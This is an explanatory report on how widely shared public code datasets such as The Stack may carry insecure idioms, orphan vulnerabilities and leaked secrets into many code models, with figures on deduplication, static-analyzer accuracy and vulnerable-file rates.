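# Shared code datasets and the spread of insecure coding patterns across code models

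## How code models learn from public code, and what a shared flaw is

A code model is a language model trained to write or complete program code. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code use code models to supply code when a programmer types a request or the beginning of a function. Much of a model's training data is code published on sites such as GitHub, which hosts software projects, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Many model developers use the same public collections of code, such as The Stack from the BigCode project, so different assistants may have learned the same mistakes. If they have, the same flaw can appear in the software of unrelated teams that use different assistants.

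### From public code to a coding assistant

The developer first builds the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text and code, by collecting files and removing duplicates and low-quality text. The corpus is then split into tokens, which are short units such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During pretraining, the network computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in a file, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the files as good or bad. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey from Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and other institutions, next-token prediction is the most widely used training task. Some code models also learn to fill a gap using the text before and after it, which suits code completion at the cursor.

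Of the 23 code models whose training stages the survey lists, developers built 16 by continuing to pretrain an existing model. A code model may therefore inherit coding patterns from training data that its developers did not choose.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further on an instruction dataset, a smaller set of tasks paired with answers. All 23 models in the survey went through this stage. People or another model can write the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

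Six of the 23, most of them recent, then went through reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, for code, from running tests. Tests mostly check that a program does what it is meant to do. He, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and code quality, that vulnerable code can compile and run correctly. Unless the developer also scores security, a reward for passing tests gives secure code no advantage over vulnerable code that passes the same tests.

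### Why the common version beats the safe one

Pretraining rewards a close match to the corpus. Suppose that at some point in a program 70 of every 100 files go on to do a thing unsafely and 30 do it safely, and that a single token decides between the two. If the model gives the unsafe token probability q, its average loss at that point is

−(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. The best the model can do is to copy the frequency in the corpus, and nothing in the formula refers to safety.

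The way a product picks tokens can then widen the gap. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes the unsafe version every time. If it samples at a low "temperature", it still favors the more common choice. Sampling at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results, so at T = 0.2 the unsafe version's share rises from 70 percent to almost 99 percent.

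*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code model Codex, predicted that the model would complete insecure code with more insecure code even when it was capable of better. The researchers tested the idea on ordinary bugs. They placed three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems, either all correct or all containing a subtle mistake. Codex wrote worse solutions after the faulty examples. The gap grew with the size of the model, and adding an instruction to write correct code closed only a little of it. The experiment varied the prompt but not the training data, so it is evidence that Codex imitated the code in its prompt, but it did not test whether flawed training files produce flawed models.

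### One vulnerable idiom

A vulnerable idiom is a common way of writing a piece of code that works but leaves a security hole. The standard example comes from SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. Here a Python program looks up a user by name, first by pasting the name into the command and then by passing it as a parameter:

```python
# string formatting: the name becomes part of the command
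cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")

# parameterized: the name travels separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

For the name "alice" the two lines return the same row, and an ordinary test passes both. Now someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the name field. In the formatted version the first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database receives

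```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The added condition is always true, so the database returns every user. The parameterized version treats the same input as a name, which matches no user. *CWE-89*, the entry for this weakness in the list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes variants in which the attacker deletes a table or runs commands on the server. It also describes a 2008 case in which attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single injection string that worked against many programs.

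Current models do not simply repeat this idiom. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) gave nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) tasks that Stack Overflow users had already answered. On the database tasks, the models parameterized their queries 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the human answers. The human sample was small, with 117 answers over 31 tasks, and the scoring relied on simple text patterns, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The models did worse on hardcoded secrets, which are passwords or keys written straight into the program. A hardcoded client secret appeared in 36 percent of the relevant model outputs and in none of the human answers. Rashidi attributes this to models writing whole runnable programs with every value filled in, while a person posting a snippet leaves the configuration to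 the reader. The frequency of a habit in public code therefore influences what a model writes, but later training and the form of the request can both change it.

### Naming flaws and finding them

Two public catalogues provide the terms for describing flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers types of weakness, so SQL injection is CWE-89 in any program and any language. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers particular known vulnerabilities in particular software. MITRE ranks the types of weakness using CVE records, 39,080 of them in the latest round. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts SQL injection second, behind cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a web page that other people open. A newly generated program with a formatted query is an instance of CWE-89, but it has no CVE number unless someone finds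 the flaw in released software and registers it.

Nobody can read thousands of generated programs by hand, so most researchers use static analyzers, which look for suspect patterns in code without running it. The usual ones are Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit. Bandit's rule B608, for instance, looks for SQL commands assembled from strings. Other analyzers trace data from where it enters a program to where the program uses it.

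An analyzer's rules can match formatted SQL because the pattern is visible in the code. *SPLASH* (2026) observes that a missing check, such as an absent test of whether the user may see a record, often leaves no pattern to match. Analyzers also lose track of data when a program reaches the database through a library whose code they cannot inspect, and they raise false alarms when a program has validated its input in a way they do not recognize. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) rewrote the queries that had produced 500 hand-reviewed false alarms in Java. The new queries removed over 80 percent of the reviewed false alarms but only 16 percent of those in the full dataset, and they stopped detecting one in eight of the known real flaws.

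Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, manually checked 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for tasks that targeted particular security weaknesses. They judged 39 percent of the programs vulnerable to the weakness their task targeted.

| Analyzer | Share of real flaws found | Share of alarms that were right |
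|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |

Semgrep passed 60 percent of the programs as secure and the human reviewers passed 61 percent, but the match was largely luck, because about 200 false alarms cancelled out about 200 misses. So an analyzer can give a roughly correct vulnerability rate for a model while being wrong about a third of the individual programs, and comparisons between models depend on the individual programs. If one analyzer grades the code of five models, a harmless habit they share that sets off false alarms will look like a shared flaw, and a weakness for which the analyzer has no rule will seem absent from all five. *SecDrift* (2026), which ran Bandit and Semgrep together, therefore reports a flag rate and does not claim that an attacker could exploit what the tools flagged.

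### Four problems that go by one name

Complaints about "bad training data" run together several problems that need different evidence and different remedies.

Many programmers have independently written vulnerable idioms such as the formatted query, so finding one in a model's output does not show which training files the model learned it from.

A copied vulnerable file contains a specific bug, often one with a CVE number. Software projects copy files from one another freely, so when the maintainers of the original fix the bug, it remains in the copies as an orphan vulnerability. A dataset can hold such copies years after the official fix. To show that a model has reproduced one, a researcher has to match the output to the code in that file.

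Code with an outdated library call was correct when somebody wrote it, but the library has since changed. Maintainers mark old functions for replacement or removal, and a function marked this way is called a deprecated API. He and colleagues give the example of `urllib2`, a Python 2 library for fetching web pages that does not exist in Python 3. Code that imports it in Python 3 stops with an error, whereas the formatted query runs without one. Some outdated calls are also insecure, but many are only broken or about to break, and He and colleagues classify them as correctness problems.

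Code can create a license problem even if it has no defects. Permissive licenses let others reuse code with few conditions, while copyleft licenses require anyone who distributes a derived work to release it on the same terms. If an assistant reproduces a copyleft function in a company's closed-source product, the company may have a legal problem. No analyzer can detect this from the code alone, because it depends on where the code came from.

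A single output can combine several of these. The review by He and colleagues opens with a made-up registration page of about twenty lines that contains both a formatted SQL query and a call that the data library pandas has since removed.

### Shared flaws, common-mode flaws and the argument to test

A shared flaw is one that appears in the output of several models, whatever the reason. A common-mode flaw is a shared flaw with a common cause, such as the same training data. Anyone with access to the models can observe a shared flaw, but calling it common-mode is a causal claim, and agreement between models is weak evidence for it.

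Two models can fail on the same tasks more often than they would by chance because some tasks are more error-prone than others. Suppose each model writes flawed code on 30 percent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 9 percent. Now suppose neither model fails on half the tasks, and each fails 60 percent of the time on the other half, independently of the other model. Each still fails on 30 percent of tasks overall, but both fail on 18 percent, twice the rate expected by chance. A vague prompt or a library with an unsafe default could make a task error-prone for both models, even if their training data were entirely separate.

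The worry about shared datasets can then be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Many models learn from the same code.
2. That code contains flaws.
3. Models reproduce flaws that were in their training data.
4. The sharing explains why different models show the same flaws.

The first three claims could all be true and the fourth false. If two developers trained models on separate halves of GitHub, with no file in common, each half would still be full of SQL queries built by string formatting, because programmers everywhere write them. The two models might well make the same mistakes. The cause would then be a common habit among programmers, and cleaning one popular dataset would not help a model trained on other code. If the overlap is the cause, cleaning that dataset should help every model trained on it.

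Published work often adopts the fourth premise without testing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) asserts that models trained on similar data share its vulnerability patterns "to a first approximation". *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models failed consistently when they allocated memory in C, even under explicit security instructions, and inferred a training-data effect from the scarcity of overflow checks in public C code. That is a reasonable guess, but models would also fail consistently if the task were hard for all of them. Hardcoded credentials have two rival explanations. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) suggests that models produce them often because they are common in public repositories, while Rashidi blames the drive to deliver a complete program. A researcher cannot tell which explanation is right by counting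 credentials in the output. They would have to change the training data and hold the rest of the model fixed, and He and colleagues found few studies that do so.

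## The code datasets that many models share

The first premise is that many models learn from the same code, which is easiest to check when developers publish their data. The Stack is the best-known public collection, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* ranks it as the most influential pretraining resource for code models. BigCode released the first version in 2022 and the second in 2024. It is an open collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face released a third version in 2026.

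### How BigCode built The Stack

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 220.9 million names of repositories, the project folders that GitHub hosts. The names came from events between January 2015 and March 2022 in GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity. The researchers downloaded 137.4 million of these repositories; some of the others no longer existed or had become private. The downloaded repositories held 51.8 billion files, but only 5.3 billion distinct ones, because programmers often copy files.

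The team then looked for licenses. GHArchive listed one for 26.4 million repositories, and the team ran an automated search for license files on the rest. That search found no license in more than 80 percent of repositories. Keeping only permissively licensed files cut the code in 30 popular languages from 29.6 terabytes (TB) to 3.1 TB. A file qualified if at least one repository containing it had a permissive license, so a copyleft file copied into a permissive project could be included.

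Removing near-duplicates came next. Exact copies are easy to find, but many files differ from one another only in a comment or a few lines. To compare two files, the team broke each into a set of small pieces and calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of pieces that both sets contain divided by the number that either contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of files directly would take far too long, so MinHash reduces each file to a signature of 256 numbers. The share of numbers on which two signatures agree estimates J. An index then picks out pairs whose signatures partly match, and the program groups similar files and discards the surplus copies. At a threshold of 0.85, this step removed 39 percent of the permissively licensed files and 54 percent of their volume. According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), the pieces in version 1 were single tokens.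 BigCode later switched to runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7, and kept those settings for version 2.

For version 2, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, rather than downloading GitHub again. They still left out copyleft and commercial code, but they now kept files with no license.

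To filter for quality, fifteen volunteers then looked at samples from about 1,000 file extensions and rejected 130 of the extensions. Automatic rules removed tool-generated files and files with very long lines, few letters or large blocks of encoded data.

Developers can look up their code in an online tool, "Am I in The Stack", and ask BigCode to remove it from its dataset, *The Stack*. BigCode applies these requests to the next release. The changelog shows that version 1.3 left out repositories whose owners had opted out before July 29, 2026, more than three years after the previous cut-off. Deleting a file from the dataset does not change models already trained on older releases.

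Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* comes from a fresh crawl of 224 million GitHub repositories, which ended in August 2025. Hugging Face gives these sizes for the three versions:

| Version | Code up to | Full dataset | Without near-duplicates | Filtered training subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 6.4 TB | 2.9 TB | about 200 billion tokens |
| 2 | 2023 | 67.5 TB | 32.1 TB | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens |
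| 3 | 2025 | 113.7 TB | 99.3 TB | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |

Version 3 grew partly because it corrected an error in version 2. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that, while building version 3, the team found a bug that had made version 2 discard more files than intended.

None of the published recipes includes a search for vulnerable code. BigCode's security warnings concern malware, which is code written to do harm. Kocetkov and colleagues removed a handful of repositories that set off an internal security tool during the download, but told users that they had not fully scanned the dataset for malware. BigCode removed some malicious files in version 1.2 and called its list of them "not exhaustive". Lozhkov and colleagues report removing malicious code from version 2, and Hugging Face still warns that version 3 may contain some. Even a perfect malware scan would not remove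 the formatted SQL query, because its programmer meant no harm.

### Models that use The Stack or a part of it

BigCode trained SantaCoder (2022) and StarCoder (2023) on version 1 of The Stack, and the three StarCoder2 models (2024) on version 2. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that Mify-Coder's developers relied mainly on version 2 for their code, and that source code made up 78 percent of all training tokens. Hugging Face trained its small general model SmolLM3, also from 2025, on code in 16 of version 2's languages. Nvidia and the programming-tools company JetBrains also trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

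These models share a dataset. If two developers downloaded the same release and it contained a vulnerable file, both had that file in their training data unless they filtered it out. Deleting the file from The Stack would keep it out of models trained on later releases.

Code models also shared datasets before The Stack. Kocetkov and colleagues report that four models from 2022, AlphaCode, BLOOM, CodeGen and InCoder, all used the same snapshot of GitHub, which Google offers through its BigQuery service.

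Other developers use a subset that someone else derived from The Stack. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes this as common practice for open code data. Two large collections of openly licensed text include such subsets. *Common Corpus* (2025) contains 283 billion tokens of code from versions 1 and 2 of The Stack, filtered again for license and quality. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) takes code from version 2 and relies on BigCode's license detection, so it inherits any mistakes BigCode made.

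Code from The Stack can enter a model's training data through derived subsets, so a search for the dataset's name can miss most of it. *OctoLong* (2026) describes a dataset for further training after the main pretraining. One part of it, made up of code and related text, contains about 7.2 million samples. Only 61,111 of those, less than 1 percent, come directly from The Stack v2. Another 2.8 million, or 39 percent, come from a subset of algorithmic code that the makers of the model OpenCoder selected from The Stack v2. The same part also includes synthetic code from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

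Deletions also do not reliably pass down such chains. A file that BigCode removes stays in the OpenCoder subset until somebody rebuilds that subset. Even then, it stays in the training mixes of everyone who has already copied the subset. A developer who trains on a derived subset may not know that the original has changed.

### Separate scrapes of the same source

Many developers collect code themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek scraped GitHub for code to train DeepSeek-Coder, and reports 2 trillion training tokens, 87 percent of them code. OpenAI had earlier taken 179 gigabytes (GB) of Python from 54 million public repositories for Codex, and it never released the data. The chip maker Nvidia also collects its own code but publishes much of it, so one company's scrape can become a shared dataset. Its *Nemotron Data Catalogue* lists a corpus from GitHub and another of 428 billion tokens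 from web pages that contain code.

The most direct link to a large commercial assistant comes from Microsoft. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) names public GitHub repositories among its sources and lists code files, pull requests (proposed changes with their discussion) and commit histories. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* announces that GitHub Copilot uses the model.

Files are copied so often on GitHub that even separate scrapes are likely to overlap heavily. In the crawl for version 1, each distinct file appeared almost ten times on average. Suppose two developers split GitHub's repositories in half at random, with none in common. A file with copies in ten repositories would be missing from a given half with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The number of copies varies widely, however, from one for many files to a huge number for popular library files.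 The overlap would therefore be largest for copied files, which are the ones that can spread a specific bug.

Almost all published code data comes from public repositories. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial code, notes that the earlier datasets it reviews all draw on platforms such as GitHub and GitLab. To keep a flaw out of models that share only this source, somebody would have to fix the code on GitHub, or every model developer would have to screen the code they scrape.

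### Whether filtering makes the scrapes differ in security

Developers filter the code they scrape in different ways. Chopra notes that DeepSeek removed duplicates by comparing whole repositories, while OpenCoder compared single files. Microsoft removed near-duplicates across all its sources at once. These choices change how much code a model is trained on and what that code looks like. They would change how secure the code is only if a filter removed insecure files at a different rate from secure ones.

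For some languages, the filters behind StarCoder2 hardly had the chance. The figures that Lozhkov and colleagues give make it possible to calculate how many files survived between the near-deduplicated version 2 and the data for the largest StarCoder2 model:

| Language | Files before (millions) | Files after (millions) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.9 | 56.2 | 99% |
| PHP | 46.0 | 45.1 | 98% |
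| C | 20.8 | 19.2 | 92% |
| JavaScript | 108.9 | 66.9 | 61% |
| Java | 154.3 | 62.3 | 40% |
| HTML | 90.2 | 5.2 | 6% |

Only 1.3 percent of the Python files were removed. Even if all of them had been vulnerable, removing them would have lowered the share of vulnerable Python files by little more than one percentage point. The larger cuts had other reasons. The HTML filter dropped pages with little visible text, and Java and JavaScript each ended up at almost exactly 200 GB, which looks like a size limit.

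The formatted SQL query would pass all the automatic rules, since its lines are short and consist mostly of letters.

One step does address a security problem. For the training subsets of versions 2 and 3, Hugging Face uses a model called StarPII to detect personal data, including passwords and keys, and replaces what it finds with placeholders. This makes a code model less likely to repeat somebody's real password. The surrounding code stays, however, so the code model is still trained on programs that assign a password directly in the source, and redaction probably does little to prevent it from hardcoding secrets. The full version 3, which Hugging Face offers to developers who want to apply their own filters, is not redacted.

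Deduplication has a subtler effect, because a security fix often changes only a line or two. Take a file of 300 tokens, which contains 296 runs of five tokens, and suppose that no run occurs twice. Replacing six neighboring tokens to fix a flaw changes ten of those runs. The old and new versions then share 286 runs out of 306 in total, so

J = 286 / 306 ≈ 0.93,

far above the threshold of 0.7. The program treats the vulnerable file and the fixed one as near-duplicates, and usually only one of them survives.

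From each group of near-duplicates, version 3 keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Hugging Face breaks ties by the number of forks (copies of a project that others have made), then by license, then by age. Popularity may favor a well-maintained original over a forgotten copy, which would help a little, but Hugging Face doesn't check which version has the fix. The rule also applies only to near-duplicates, so an unpopular project with original code stays in. For example, the first two entries in the dataset's online preview, a trainee's weekend project and an exercise in building a navigation bar, have no stars.

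Which copy deduplication keeps matters more when a developer trains on every past version of each file, as some newer datasets allow. Chopra ran BigCode's published deduplication script on the histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. The script kept the current version of only 40 to 52 percent of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest first raised this to 94 percent with almost no overhead. Version 2 of The Stack avoided the problem because it took only one state of each repository. Chopra measured the age of the surviving files, not their security, but a developer who keeps an old version at random will sometimes keep one from before a security fix.

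Deduplication can also reduce the influence of a copied vulnerable file, since it keeps only one of a thousand near-identical copies. It does much less to reduce vulnerable idioms. When two programmers both build SQL queries by string formatting, their files usually have little else in common, so deduplication keeps both and the idiom stays about as frequent as before.

Quality classifiers, models that score files and discard the worst, could remove more insecure code if they rated it as poor. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 for tasks that included judging data quality, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers the predecessor of the company's current model. Microsoft also calls its data "safety-filtered" but doesn't say whether the filtering covers vulnerable code.

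Kocetkov and colleagues tested how filtering affects a model, but they measured only whether its programs work. They trained small models on Python code with and without near-duplicates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 27 to 37 percent after deduplication. So developers have a good reason to deduplicate whether or not it improves security. Finding out whether it does would require comparing the rate of insecure files before and after each filter, or the security of the code the resulting models write.

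### What is known about closed models

The evidence that code models share datasets is best for models that few people use. StarCoder2's developers published identifiers for every source file, while the companies behind the leading assistants keep their datasets secret. The European Union's AI Act now requires them and other developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026.

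OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It lists source code among the kinds of text used in training and among the contents of other public datasets, but it names no code dataset. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl and refers to specialized datasets from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It also lists open-source software among the material from the company's web crawls. The Stack fits Anthropic's description of specialized datasets, since Hugging Face hosts it, but so do many other datasets.

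The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. By December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked a required one. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4 each received a D+ for usefulness, although DeepSeek had been fairly open about DeepSeek-Coder. SmolLM3 received a B+. The lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most companies name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no company lists the websites it crawls.

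The case for overlap therefore rests on inference. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge training on public code. GitHub is the main source of the public code datasets that researchers can examine, Microsoft names it as a source, and OpenAI used it for Codex. Because so many files exist in several copies, any two large samples of GitHub will have files in common. Developers would have to make an unusual effort to avoid that overlap while building a strong code model from public code. The leading closed models very likely share a source with the open ones, but whether they share The Stack or a subset of it is unknown.

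When a model's training data is secret, researchers sometimes use The Stack as a stand-in. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), for example, treated version 2 as the training corpus when estimating whether code models had already been trained on a bug or its fix. That is close to accurate for StarCoder2, but for a closed model it assumes that the model was trained on The Stack, which is part of what a test of the first premise should establish.

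It is also unclear how much the shared code matters in a closed model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If that text included one copy of the whole training subset of The Stack v2, the subset would make up less than 6 percent of the text, though perhaps a much larger share of the code. The corpus also includes private datasets, material from users and text generated by OpenAI's earlier models, and a competitor would have its own versions of these.

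Researchers can look up whether a particular vulnerable file was in StarCoder2's training data. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, they can only search for traces of the file in the code the model writes.

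## Vulnerable code inside the datasets

It is hard to say how much flawed public code reaches the training datasets. Published figures range from 0.02 percent to 97 percent because researchers count very different things. Some look for files that a programmer later fixed, which finds particular known bugs. Others run a static analyzer over the code, which mostly finds vulnerable idioms.

### Looking for files that somebody later fixed

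Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, relied on fixes that maintainers had already made. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies each version of a file by a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash wherever they are stored, and changing a single character produces a different one. The Stack v2 lists the hash of every file. World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public repositories, has hashes for more than 26 billion file versions, along with the history of how each one changed. The method works as follows:

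1. Look up the hash of a file from The Stack v2 in World of Code.
2. Find every commit, in any repository, that replaced this version with a newer one. A commit is a recorded change with a message from the programmer.
3. Search the messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "error". If one appears, count the old version as buggy.
4. Search the messages for a CVE number. If one appears, count the old version as vulnerable.

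Searching all repositories matters because the repository BigCode took a file from may never have changed it, even if another project fixed the same file years ago.

Jahanshahi and Mockus examined two lists of files from BigCode's dataset. The "full" list has 582.9 million distinct files in more than 600 languages, and "smol", the most heavily filtered version, has 87.2 million files in 17 languages. A newer version existed for 17.3 percent of the files in the full list and 10.2 percent of those in smol. The median date of the updates was June 2020, so at least half of them were available well before BigCode built the dataset.

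In smol, 19,944 files had a later version whose commit message named a CVE. The messages named 6,947 different CVEs. The rate is

19,944 / 87,175,702 ≈ 0.023%,

or about one file in 4,400.

A larger figure from the same study, 2.36 percent, is the share of bug-fixed files in the full list whose fix named a CVE. The share of all files is much smaller, 0.07 percent or about one file in 1,400, because only 17.3 percent of files had a newer version and only 17.3 percent of those had a bug fix.

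Even this product is only approximate, because its parts come from different samples. Jahanshahi and Mockus measured the share of files with newer versions on a random 1/128 of the files, but the shares of fixes on a random 1/128 of the *commits*. If hundreds of projects have copied a file, hundreds of commits may have changed it, so it is far more likely to appear in a sample of commits. The researchers write that readers can multiply either sample by 128 to get totals, but this doesn't work for files in the commit sample. It gives 649 million updated files in a list of 583 million files. In smol, it gives about 97,000 files with a CVE fix, almost five times the 19,944 that the researchers found by searching the whole list. The rate of one in 4,400 comes from that complete search and does not have this problem.

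The keyword search also introduces errors. Of 20 supposed bug fixes that the researchers checked by hand, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that upgrades a whole library may name one CVE while changing many harmless files, and the method counts every changed file as vulnerable.

Other errors make the count too low. It misses flaws that nobody has noticed and those fixed without naming a CVE, as maintainers often do. In the full list, 58 percent of files had never changed since their creation, so the method could not find a flaw in any of them. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people used this code, but they did not test that. Matching exact hashes also misses snippets that programmers paste into otherwise new files, such as an insecure file server that has circulated since 2010.

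Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether the flawed files affect the code that models write. They assumed that the files do, and identified this as a question for later research. Through the same matching, they also found files with the wrong license.

### Orphan vulnerabilities

BigCode took only the latest state of each repository for version 2, so it may seem odd that the dataset has so many outdated files. The likely explanation is copying, since the latest state of one project can include an old copy of another project's file. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, used World of Code to trace several orphan vulnerabilities, the holes that remain in such copies after a fix to the original. In 2021 they checked which version of the affected file each project had:

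| Vulnerability | Year of fix | Projects with a vulnerable version | Projects with a known fixed version | Projects with another version, status unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12652 in libpng | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| CVE-2021-3449 in OpenSSL | 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |
| Heartbleed in OpenSSL | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |

Libpng is a library for reading PNG images, and OpenSSL encrypts internet connections. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, was one of the most publicized security holes ever found, which may be why so many projects fixed it. Of the 121 projects that hadn't fixed it, 113 had been inactive since before the fix came out.

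The libpng total includes many forks and abandoned projects, and it counts all 951 earlier versions of the file as vulnerable. Reid and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only independent projects with a commit in the previous 18 months, which left 1,457. They inspected 88 of these by hand and confirmed the vulnerable file in 82. They offered a patch to the maintainers of all 82. Seven accepted it, one updated the library, two chose to keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 had not replied within two weeks.

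Maintainers may not know that code they have copied is vulnerable. GitHub's Dependabot warns projects about vulnerable libraries, but it checks only the libraries that a project declares, so it misses copied files. It flagged none of the libpng copies. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a similar result for JavaScript. Wyss and colleagues found 6,292 packages that contained an undeclared copy of another package, and 207 of them had vulnerabilities that the standard audit tool could not detect. For fixes that maintainers did carry over to a copy, Ramkisoen and colleagues measured a median delay of 27 weeks.

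*Did You Forkget It?* (2025), the largest search so far, examined forks of 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and identified 1.7 million as potentially unpatched. The original projects' maintainers confirmed nine high-severity cases in forks that people actively use. Each case has to be checked manually, so the true number remains very uncertain.

For a training dataset, the number of distinct files matters more than the number of projects. The 63,441 projects with the libpng vulnerability contain at most 951 different versions of one file, and near-deduplication removes most of those. The bug is copied so widely that a large crawl will almost certainly include it, but deduplicated training data may contain only a few copies.

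### Why the estimates differ so much

Static analyzers give much higher rates than version histories because they flag suspect patterns whether or not anyone has ever fixed them. Bandit flagged about 6 percent of the Python functions in *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), and Semgrep flagged 4.98 percent of those in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025). The two rates are not directly comparable because Semgrep also flagged general quality problems such as dead code. Only a fifth of the functions it flagged, about 1 percent of the total, had a security problem.

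The highest figures come from Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*. They ran Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, on three training datasets and got at least one message for 39, 69 and 97 percent of the samples. Many messages were about long lines or bad indentation. Others were about undefined variables, often because the dataset's builders had cut a function out of the file that defined them. Bandit flagged between 1.6 and 10.3 percent of the samples in the same datasets.

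Even the security figures need careful interpretation. In Code Clippy, three quarters of Bandit's alarms were about `assert`, a statement that stops a program when a condition is false. Python can skip these statements in optimized mode, so using one to check a password would be dangerous, but using one in a test or a routine sanity check is harmless. Bandit also could not read 53 percent of the Code Clippy files, many of which were notebooks or documentation with a Python file extension. The dataset's 10.3 percent rate rises to 22 percent when only the readable files are counted.

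Several studies found rates of around 5 or 6 percent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they analyzed much of the same code. *Taught by the Flawed* used CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from popular GitHub repositories, and one of Siddiq's datasets is a cleaned version of it. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) also took the human-written functions in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* from CodeSearchNet. Using only Semgrep's security rules, they flagged 5.6 percent of the Python functions and 3.0 percent of the Java functions.

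| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and colleagues | Python samples with any Pylint message | 39–97% |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Python samples with a Bandit alarm | 1.6–10.3% |
| *Taught by the Flawed* | Python functions with a Bandit alarm | 6% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Python functions with a Semgrep security alarm | 5.6% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Java functions with a Semgrep security alarm | 3.0% |
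| *Quality In, Quality Out* | Python functions with any Semgrep alarm | 5.0% |
| *Quality In, Quality Out* | Python functions with a Semgrep security alarm | about 1% |
| Jahanshahi and Mockus | Files with a later fix that names a CVE | 0.02% |

Only the last row describes The Stack. If insecure patterns are as common there as in other public code, they far outnumber bugs registered as CVEs. The largest StarCoder2 model was trained on 56.2 million Python files. If analyzers flagged an insecure pattern in 1 percent of them, that would be 562,000 files in one language, compared with 19,944 files with a later CVE fix across all 17 languages in smol. Some of the flagged files would be false alarms, but analyzers also miss many real flaws.

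### Live passwords and keys

Truffle Security, a company that makes a tool for finding leaked passwords and keys, noticed that different language models told programmers to write keys directly into their code. To see whether training data was the reason, the company scanned the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, which covers 2.67 billion web pages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 different passwords and keys that still worked. The scanner tested each one by logging in to the service it belonged to, so the count has few false alarms.

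The secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand. One key for a service that rates how walkable a neighborhood is appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Keys for the email service Mailchimp were the most commonly leaked type. Developers had put nearly 1,500 different ones in the code of public web pages, where any visitor could read them.

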